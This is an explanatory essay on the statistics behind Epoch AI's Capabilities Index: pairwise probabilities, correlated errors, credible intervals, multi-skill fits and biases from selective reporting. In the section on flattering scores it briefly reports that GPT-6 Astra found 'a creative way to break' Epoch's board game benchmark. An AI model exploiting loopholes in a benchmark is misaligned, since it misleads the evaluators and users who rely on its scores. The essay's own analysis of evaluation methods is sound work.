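Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch's convergence checks require the simulation's draws to be as informative as at least 400 independent draws. At that minimum, the simulation error would be about two percentage points for the 72% figure and half a point for the 99% figure.

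### Why two ranges are not enough

The draws have to stay paired. In this invented example, AI model Y has the same five values in both columns, but in a different order.

| Draw | X | Y, rising with X | Y, falling as X rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 158.5 | 162.5 |
| 2 | 161 | 159.5 | 161.5 |
| 3 | 162 | 160.5 | 160.5 |
| 4 | 163 | 161.5 | 159.5 |
| 5 | 164 | 162.5 | 158.5 |
| X is higher in | | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

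Y has the same mean and range in both columns, but the probability that X is more capable than Y is 100% in one and 60% in the other. A published range describes only one AI model, so it doesn't show how X's values are paired with Y's.

With bell-shaped posteriors, a formula replaces the counting. If the two standard deviations are s₁ and s₂ and the correlation between the errors is r, then

standard deviation of the gap = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

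If one AI model scores 162 and another scores 160, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their 90% credible intervals are 159.5 to 164.5 and 157.5 to 162.5, which overlap by three points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the gap between the scores is √(2.25 + 2.25), or about 2.1 points. The 2-point gap is 0.94 times that, so the probability that the first model is more capable is about 83%.

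| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the gap | Probability that the first is more capable |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.6 | 78% |
| 0 | 2.1 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 98% |

The two intervals are the same in every row. With independent errors and ranges of equal width, two 90% ranges overlap until the probability that one model is more capable than the other reaches 99%. Treating overlapping ranges as a tie, as people often do, is therefore much too strict.

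### Where the correlation comes from

The errors in two AI models' capability estimates are correlated mostly because the models share benchmarks. Suppose two models have taken only ARC-AGI, and one scored 60% and the other 50%. The benchmark's fitted curve puts the second model's capability at the benchmark's difficulty, 145.4, and the first's 1.9 points higher, at 147.3. If the difficulty is really 147.4, both capabilities go up by two points and the gap is still 1.9. An error in the slope changes the size of the gap, to 2.3 points at a slope of 0.18 or 1.7 at 0.24, but only noise in the two scores can reverse the order.

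If one AI model was tested only on WeirdML and another only on ARC-AGI, an error in the estimate of ARC-AGI's difficulty would change only the second model's estimated capability, which could reverse their order. Comparisons are therefore most precise between models tested on the same benchmarks. These models were usually released around the same time, since evaluators seldom run old benchmarks on new models.

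The common scale adds more correlation. An error in GPT-5's estimated capability moves everything at the frontier in the same direction. This widens the ranges but doesn't affect the comparison, because converting a draw to ECI points shifts and stretches all its capabilities together and keeps them in the same order. (The order would flip only in a draw that put GPT-5 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is practically impossible with 20 points between them.)

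For example, suppose two AI models score 169 and 167, each with an independent error of one point from its own results. Without any error in the anchors, their ranges would be 167.4 to 170.6 and 165.4 to 168.6. With an error of one point in each anchor, the ranges would be 165.1 to 172.9 and 163.3 to 170.7. These ranges are more than twice as wide and overlap much more, but the probability that the first model is more capable is 92% in both cases.

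Comparisons with an anchor are simpler. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 in every draw, so the probability that another AI model is more capable is the share of that model's draws above 150. The other model's range is enough for a rough estimate. Epoch AI's September data put GPT-5.1 at 149.6, with a range from 148.6 to 150.8. If that range had come from a bell-shaped posterior, GPT-5.1 would have about a 30% chance of being more capable than GPT-5.

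The posterior leaves out some correlation because, given the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, Epoch's likelihood treats each score's deviation from the curve as independent of the others. But two AI models from one developer may be good at the same kinds of task, so that they both score above the curve on some benchmarks and both score below it on others. Those deviations would largely cancel when the two are compared, so Epoch's probability would be too close to 50%. For two AI models with opposite strengths, it would be too close to 0% or 100%.

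Epoch's 99% probability suggests that errors in the scores of frontier models are substantially correlated. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, before the switch, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166. If its score stayed there, it was three points behind Astra's 169 in November. A 99% probability requires a lead of 2.33 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the difference in scores would be about 1.3 points. Under the former fit, ranges for scores above 160 were typically 5.9 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of 1.8 points for each score. If errors of that size were independent, a three-point lead would give a probability of only 88%. Reaching 99% requires a correlation of about 0.74, or narrower ranges than before. This estimate is rough because it mixes scores from two fits and both scores are rounded.

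If the gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 is about equally uncertain, a 72% probability corresponds to a lead of 0.8 points. That is consistent with the October newsletter, in which the two models tied for first.

### What the probability is about

The statistical model defines capability as a single number underlying all of an AI model's benchmark scores, and the probability refers to capability in this sense. Epoch AI compares it to what an IQ test is meant to capture, a broad ability rather than performance on specific skills. An AI model can therefore have a 99% probability of being more capable than another and still be the worse choice for a particular job. In September, Lee found Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software engineering.

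The probability that one AI model is more capable than another differs from the chance that it gets the higher score on a benchmark. Suppose two models are known to have capabilities of exactly 169 and 167, so the first is certainly more capable. Both take a benchmark with a difficulty of 168 and a noise level of 0.1.

| | Slope 0.21, as on ARC-AGI | Slope 0.08, as on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 169 | 55% | 52% |
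| Expected score at 167 | 45% | 48% |
| Chance that the more capable AI model scores higher | 77% | 61% |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, describe the chance of winning. According to the essay *General capability*, a lead of one unit on this kind of measure means a 73% chance of getting the higher score, and a lead of two means 88%. More games make an Elo rating more accurate, but if two players are evenly matched, each player's chance of winning stays near 50% however many games they play.

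A pairwise ECI probability moves towards 0% or 100% as data accumulate, even if the estimated gap between the two models stays the same. For example, if the estimated gap is one point with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the probability is 72%. With the same gap, four times as much data would halve the standard deviation and raise the probability to 88%, and sixteen times as much would raise it to 99%.

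So a high probability doesn't mean a big lead. If a gap is 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is a 99% probability that the first AI model is more capable and also a 99% probability that it leads by less than one point. Statisticians handle this with a region of practical equivalence. evaluma's *Evaluating a Benchmark from a Bayesian Perspective*, a software tutorial, explains it with two AI models that score 85.14% and 85.13%, a difference no one would base a choice on. The user picks a threshold and counts anything smaller as a tie. For the pair at 162 and 160 with a correlation of 0.5, a threshold of one ECI point splits the 91% and 9% into three parts:

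- 75% that the first AI model leads by more than a point
- 23% that they are within a point of each other
- 2% that the second leads by more than a point

Epoch could use the same draws to compute the probability that one model leads another by more than a chosen number of points. This would be more useful than the simple probability to anyone deciding whether to switch AI models, though somebody would have to choose the threshold. The result would also depend slightly on the anchors, because they determine the size of a point.

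*General capability* also criticises the ECI on the grounds that modelling assumptions dictate the intervals on its scale. This matters less for pairwise probabilities, because stretching the scale between 160 and 170 would change the size of Astra's lead but not which AI model is ahead in any draw.

Other assumptions do affect these probabilities. Tim H objected that the index is sensitive to how Epoch clips perfect scores, and in the earlier worked example a different cut-off moved an AI model by about one point. If the standard deviation of the gap is 1.3 points, as estimated above, a one-point shift against Astra would lower the 72% to 43%, making Opus 5.5 more likely to be the more capable model. A one-point shift in Astra's favour would raise the 72% to 91%. An unfavourable one-point shift would lower the 99% only to 94%. The actual effect would be smaller if both AI models had perfect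 scores on the same benchmarks, since their estimated capabilities would move together.

### How to read 72%

A probability of 72% means odds of about 2.6 to 1. If Epoch's assumptions are right, the favoured model is more capable in about 72 of every 100 pairs with this probability. A 72% probability is too low to conclude that Astra is better, but it is still useful evidence, even though it falls short of 95%, the usual standard for statistical significance.

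How high the probability needs to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. If Astra and Opus 5.5 are equal in price and everything else, someone who wants the more capable model should pick Astra even at 55%. A journalist who wants to report that OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic needs much more than 72%. For most practical choices between the two models, price, speed and results on the task in question should probably matter more than this probability.

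### Which of several is best

Pairwise probabilities do not determine how likely an AI model is to be the best of three or more. If A has a 72% probability of being more capable than B, and the same probability of being more capable than C, the probability that it is more capable than both could be anywhere from 44%, if B and C never exceed A in the same draw, to 72%, if they always do so together. With equal, independent, normally distributed errors, it is 58%, and B and C each have a 21% probability of being the best.

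A is less likely to be the best when it has more rivals. If it has five, and a 72% chance of beating each one, the same assumptions give it only a 39% chance of being the best. Each rival has about a 12% chance, so A is still the most likely to be the best, but there is a 61% chance that at least one rival is better.

The probability that an AI model is the most capable is estimated by the share of joint draws in which it has the highest capability. Unlike pairwise probabilities, these shares add up to 100% across all the AI models.

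A ranking of the top five AI models depends on four comparisons between neighbours. If each comparison has a 90% probability of being correct, the probability that the entire order is correct is between 60% and 90%, depending on how often the errors coincide. They often will, because a model that Epoch has overestimated will be too high in all its comparisons. The 264 models in Epoch's list form 34,716 pairs, so anyone who searches them for surprising results will find some that are wrong, even among comparisons with a probability of 99%.

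### Whether readers can make their own comparisons

Barry says the Bayesian model lets Epoch compare AI models directly. Readers can't easily do the same, because Epoch doesn't appear to publish the posterior draws or a tool for comparing any two AI models. Its methodology page describes how Epoch produces the draws but doesn't link to them. Before the switch, Epoch's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) offered benchmark data as CSV files and through a Python library, and its *Overview* pointed to public code and an interactive leaderboard, but none of these included draws.

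Epoch could easily publish the 4,000 draws. With capabilities for 264 AI models in each draw, they contain about a million numbers, which fit in a text file of under ten megabytes. A table of all the pairwise probabilities would be smaller, but readers couldn't use it to calculate the probability that one model is the best of several. Without the draws, a skilled reader could still refit the index in PyMC, because Epoch has published the priors, the likelihood and the sampler settings.

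Everyone else can estimate a pairwise probability from the published scores and ranges:

1. Divide the width of each 90% range by 3.3 to get its standard deviation.
2. Square the two standard deviations, add them and take the square root.
3. Divide the gap between the two scores by the result.
4. Convert the answer to a probability: 0.5 gives 69%, 1 gives 84%, 1.5 gives 93% and 2 gives 98%.

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had overlapping ranges under the previous fit. Their scores were 147.1 and 144.6, with standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.4 by this method. The gap of 2.4 points is 1.4 times the standard deviation of the difference, 1.7, so the probability that o3 is more capable is about 92%. This figure is rough because bootstrap ranges aren't posteriors, but it is well above 50%. The method also assumes independent errors, which usually puts the probability too close to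 50% for AI models tested on many of the same benchmarks. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the probability would be 97%.

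## What the ranges leave out

The credible intervals cover only the uncertainty inside the statistical model. They leave out uncertainty about its assumptions, because every posterior draw uses the same curve, gives each AI model a single capability and takes every score at face value. In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, Recht (2026) complains that people almost always express uncertainty as error bars, although most uncertainty can't be quantified. For the ECI, rough calculations can at least indicate how much some of the missing uncertainty matters.

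### One number for each AI model

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, agreed nearly as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). Ho and colleagues also found that their combined capability score usually tracked METR's time horizons better than single benchmarks did.

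Some of this agreement comes from release dates, because newer AI models are better at nearly everything. Epoch warns that AI models far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. For example, two unrelated skills might each improve by 10 points a year, with AI models scattered independently around each trend by a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the two skills would then be 0.75 among AI models released evenly over three years, but only 0.25 among those released evenly over one year. A correlation of 0.73 could therefore arise between skills that have nothing in common except that developers keep improving both.

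Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a search for a second dimension using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between AI models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation. The first component had positive weights on all the benchmarks and accounted for about half the variance. The second accounted for only slightly more variance than it would in random data. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard maths. The five AI models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

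Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, and Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one. In a contingent world, a developer could improve only one ability, and the new AI model's ECI would then be a poor guide to its other abilities, even if the credible interval were narrow.

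Later results fit the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their general scores implied. Claude's weakness in maths may be fading, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both had maths scores within one point of their general ECI. When Lee compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Astra led 166 to 164 overall but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering.

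Astra's general lead therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. If the ECI were a simple weighted average with a quarter of the weight on software engineering, Astra's other benchmarks would average 166.7 and Fable 5.1's would average 163. The two models would tie if the software share rose to 55%, and Fable 5.1 would lead at any higher share. No statistical method can determine the right share, because that depends on what one means by general capability. Epoch also publishes the domain scores, which are more useful for choosing an AI model for programming.

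### Benchmarks that resemble each other

Epoch's likelihood treats deviations from the curve as independent, but an AI model that is good at maths will probably score above the curve on several maths benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes a similar point about SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that responds more to agentic coding ability than to mathematical ability. When Ho and colleagues used their fit to predict individual scores, they noticed patterns in the errors that independent noise would not produce.

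Treating related errors as independent makes the ranges too narrow. For example, an AI model might have 16 scores, four on each of four skills, with each score alone estimating its capability with a standard deviation of 3 ECI points. The table compares independent errors with partly shared errors. In the second column, half of each score's error variance comes from a strength or weakness that affects all four benchmarks for the same skill.

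| | Independent errors | Half the variance shared within a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the combined estimate | 0.75 points | 1.19 points |
| Correct width of the 90% range | 2.5 points | 3.9 points |
| How often a range 2.5 points wide contains the true value | 90% | 70% |

The true value here is the AI model's average over the many skills the benchmarks are supposed to represent. If Epoch understated the uncertainty in the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 by the same factor, its 99% probability that Astra is more capable would fall to 93%.

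The one-half is a guess, but Epoch could estimate the real figure. Exam designers face the same problem when several questions refer to one reading passage, and they solve it by adding an unknown for how well each student copes with each passage. Epoch could add one for each AI model and each group of similar benchmarks. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* describes a way to find such groups without judging the tests' content. It starts from Epoch's data on 577 AI models and 50 benchmarks and treats two benchmarks as similar if the same AI models do well on both.

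### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026, researchers rebuilt Barry's version of the index with four skills in place of the single capability. Each benchmark has a positive weight for each skill, and the curve turns the weighted sum of an AI model's abilities into an expected score, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. For example, if a benchmark has a weight of 1 on science and 0.5 on agentic work, an AI model with abilities of 2 and 0 has the same expected score as an otherwise equal one with abilities of 1 and 2. The researchers also tried a version that required all the skills at once, but that fit didn't converge.

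They named the skills after looking at which benchmarks depended on each one:

| Skill | Benchmarks that depend on it most |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual and abstract puzzles) |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP Chemistry and Biology, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC (AI2), BoolQ |

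The dataset also included nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts, as test-takers. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and the average test-taker had about six. That is very few for estimating four abilities, and many combinations of abilities and weights fit the data equally well. Repeated runs of the sampler therefore found different sets of skills.

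Two extra priors made the runs agree on the skills. The first required better-qualified people to be at least as good at every skill, so a domain expert could never rank below a skilled generalist. The second favoured improvement from one release to the next within a family of AI models, but the data could override it. With only the first prior, the runs still found two different sets of skills. With both, all ten runs found the same four skills, but four of the runs settled on a second solution with different estimates for the human levels and 18 older or smaller AI models, mostly on agentic capabilities. Both solutions gave the same results for frontier AI models.

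The four-skill version predicted scores it hadn't seen much better than a single-capability index did. The researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how much probability a fit gives to each score when that score is missing from the data. The four-skill version came out ahead by about 1,000 ± 33, presumably in natural logarithms of probability. If the dataset had 3,000 scores, that gain would make a typical score about 1.4 times as probable. The lead over a four-skill version without the two priors was only 107 ± 18, so most of the gain came from the extra skills.

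This is strong evidence for more than one skill in that dataset, but weaker evidence against Epoch's index, because Epoch scores only AI models. Most people find ARC-AGI easy and GPQA nearly impossible, while many AI models do much better on GPQA than on ARC-AGI. A single capability can't fit both patterns, so some of the gain probably came from including people. A comparison using only AI models would be more relevant to the ECI.

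Modeling more skills also makes the results depend more on the priors. The benchmarks that most purely measure legacy question answering had no results for AI models released after mid-2024, so the estimates of that skill for frontier AI models came from the priors. Epoch's use of a single capability is a reasonable compromise with so little data, but its credible intervals don't include the error from that simplification.

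### Flattering scores

Selective reporting can inflate an AI model's score so much that its true capability falls outside the range. Suppose a developer runs eight benchmarks, each of which alone would estimate capability with a standard deviation of 3 ECI points, and publishes only the four most flattering results. Those four overstate capability by about 2.2 points on average, and the 90% range extends 2.5 points either side of the estimate. If the developer instead runs 32 benchmarks and publishes the best 16, the additional results narrow the range to 1.2 points either side, but the average overstatement is still about 2.3 points.

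If three-quarters of the AI model's scores came from Epoch's own runs and independent leaderboards, the overstatement would fall to about half a point. The overstatement is therefore largest for AI models that few outsiders have tested.

Outside testing doesn't help when developers train their AI models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that this can make it overestimate some AI models. If every developer did it to the same extent, the fit would mostly underestimate the benchmark's difficulty and leave the capability estimates unchanged. The error arises because some developers do it more than others. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the true gap between these and proprietary AI models may be larger than the gap in their ECI scores. Similarly, if developers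 now train harder towards benchmarks than they did in 2023, the index overstates progress.

Taking the best score across settings adds a smaller bias. If an AI model has four equally good settings, and each run has random noise of 3 percentage points, the best of the four scores is about 3 percentage points too high on average. In the middle of the curve, that corresponds to about 0.6 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML. An AI model with only one setting doesn't have this bias. The rule is still sensible for an index of what AI models can do at their best. Epoch could remove the bias by running the top-scoring setting again and using the second score.

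Some benchmarks are also faulty. In October 2026, Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing programme to provide consistent information about benchmark quality. Epoch reported in its newsletter that month that GPT-6 Astra had found "a creative way to break" Epoch's own board game benchmark. The fit gives less weight to a benchmark with erratic scores, but this doesn't catch faults that consistently favour the strongest AI models. If more capable AI models are also better at finding loopholes, a benchmark full of loopholes could have a smooth curve and little noise. To find such faults, someone has to look at the tasks and the answers.

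### Whether equal steps are equal

Epoch describes the ECI scale as linear. But according to the essay discussed in the last section, which criticised Epoch's intervals, equal steps on the scale are equal only by assumption, because their size depends on the shape of the curve that relates ECI to benchmark scores. With Epoch's S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes as many ECI points as going from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, going from 88% to 95% would take about a third as many points as going from 50% to 73%.

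The essay accepts that choosing another curve for all the benchmarks would probably make little difference in practice. The index covers a wide range by joining many benchmarks, and the two curves nearly agree in the middle of each benchmark's range. So long distances on the scale would stay similar even if some short ones changed.

A deeper objection is that Epoch assumes the curve relating capability to score has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, one could stretch any part of the capability scale, stretch the benchmarks' curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores, so the data would determine the order of the AI models but not the distances between them. According to the essay, the curves for chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks probably don't all have the same shape.

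Whether progress is steady or accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. When the index launched, five ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that always held, a time horizon of one minute at an ECI of 130 would imply 16 minutes at 150 and 256 minutes at 170. Both steps are 20 ECI points, but the second is 16 times as large in minutes.

Epoch AI says that a change in the rate of progress means progress has sped up or slowed down, though it doesn't claim that the absolute rate has a meaning or that everything people care about is linear in ECI points. But whether the rate changes also depends on the scale, so the faster rise since reasoning models arrived is a finding about progress in ECI points. An ECI point has a concrete meaning because it has a constant effect on a benchmark's odds, but this holds only as far as real benchmarks follow Epoch's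 curve.

The essay also suggests that changes in the benchmarks could explain some of the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, and most tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models excel. The index may therefore have started to measure a different mix of skills just as those models arrived. The essay found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, but it calls this evidence "far from conclusive".

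Epoch has some support from other measures, as its April 2026 report found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, all except WeirdML. The essay argues that METR's time horizon also joins easier and harder sets of tasks, so it could be similarly distorted. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its mix of tasks can't have shifted in this way. But this one exception is weak evidence of distortion, because WeirdML might differ from the other metrics for many reasons.

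The domain-specific indices can't settle the dispute because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that one family of AI models is unusually good at maths, but not that AI is improving faster at maths than at software engineering. A better test would be to score each AI model using only benchmarks older than it. If the acceleration disappeared, the changing mix of benchmarks would be a likely cause. Developers' training on old benchmarks could still explain some of any acceleration that remained.

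### Testing the ranges

Epoch AI requires the sampler to converge, but its methodology lists no test of whether 90% of the ranges contain what they should. Nobody can observe an AI model's capability directly, so the easiest test uses scores:

1. Hide a tenth of the benchmark scores and fit the statistical model to the rest.
2. For each hidden score, use every posterior draw to simulate a score for that AI model on that benchmark.
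3. Find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated scores.
4. Count how many of the real scores fall between them.

Repeating this for each tenth of the data would test every score once. With about 1,300 scores, chance would move the result by less than one percentage point, so a figure of 80% would clearly mean that the predicted ranges were too narrow. Ho and colleagues cross-validated the earlier fit, but they measured the size of the errors, and that fit had no predicted range for each score.

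The four-skill researchers used a related check and found that their predicted ranges were too wide. For each score, they calculated the share of the predicted distribution that lay below it. In a well-calibrated fit, these shares would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but theirs bunched in the middle.

Even a good result wouldn't prove that the ranges for capability are right. On a shallow benchmark such as WeirdML, one ECI point changes the expected score by only about two percentage points in the middle of the curve, so most of the uncertainty about a score comes from the benchmark's noise. Suppose that noise is 10 percentage points, and the fit puts the standard deviation of an AI model's capability at 1.5 ECI points when it should be 3. The predicted 90% range for scores would still contain about 86% of them. With 100 scores, that is hard to distinguish from 90%, even though the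 range for capability is half as wide as it should be.

Epoch could test those ranges by inventing capabilities for 264 AI models, simulating their benchmark scores, running the fit and counting how many ranges contain the invented values. If the simulation followed Epoch's own assumptions, this would mainly check the software. Simulating AI models with four skills, or developers who hide bad results, would be more informative, because it would show how far the share of ranges containing the invented values falls below 90%. The earlier example with partly shared errors, where that share fell to 70%, is a simple version of this test.

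Epoch could also compare early estimates with later ones. Suppose an AI model's first few scores put it at 160 with a standard deviation of 2 points, and later benchmarks alone put it at 164 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 4-point gap is 1.6 times its standard deviation of 2.5, and a gap at least this large should occur about 11% of the time if the ranges are right. One case would mean little, but if a third of AI models had gaps this large, the ranges would be too narrow. Both estimates would have to come from the Bayesian fit, which Epoch could run on its older data.

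Finally, Epoch could refit the index without some benchmarks. Leaving out one benchmark at a time would take 59 refits and identify any that has too much influence. Leaving out a whole group, such as all the maths benchmarks, would be a harder test because no similar benchmarks would remain to compensate. The domain-specific indices already provide part of this information, and Epoch says they show how the choice of benchmarks affects scores. Astra's maths and software engineering scores were six points apart in September, about the full width of a typical 90% range for models scoring above 160 under the old fit.
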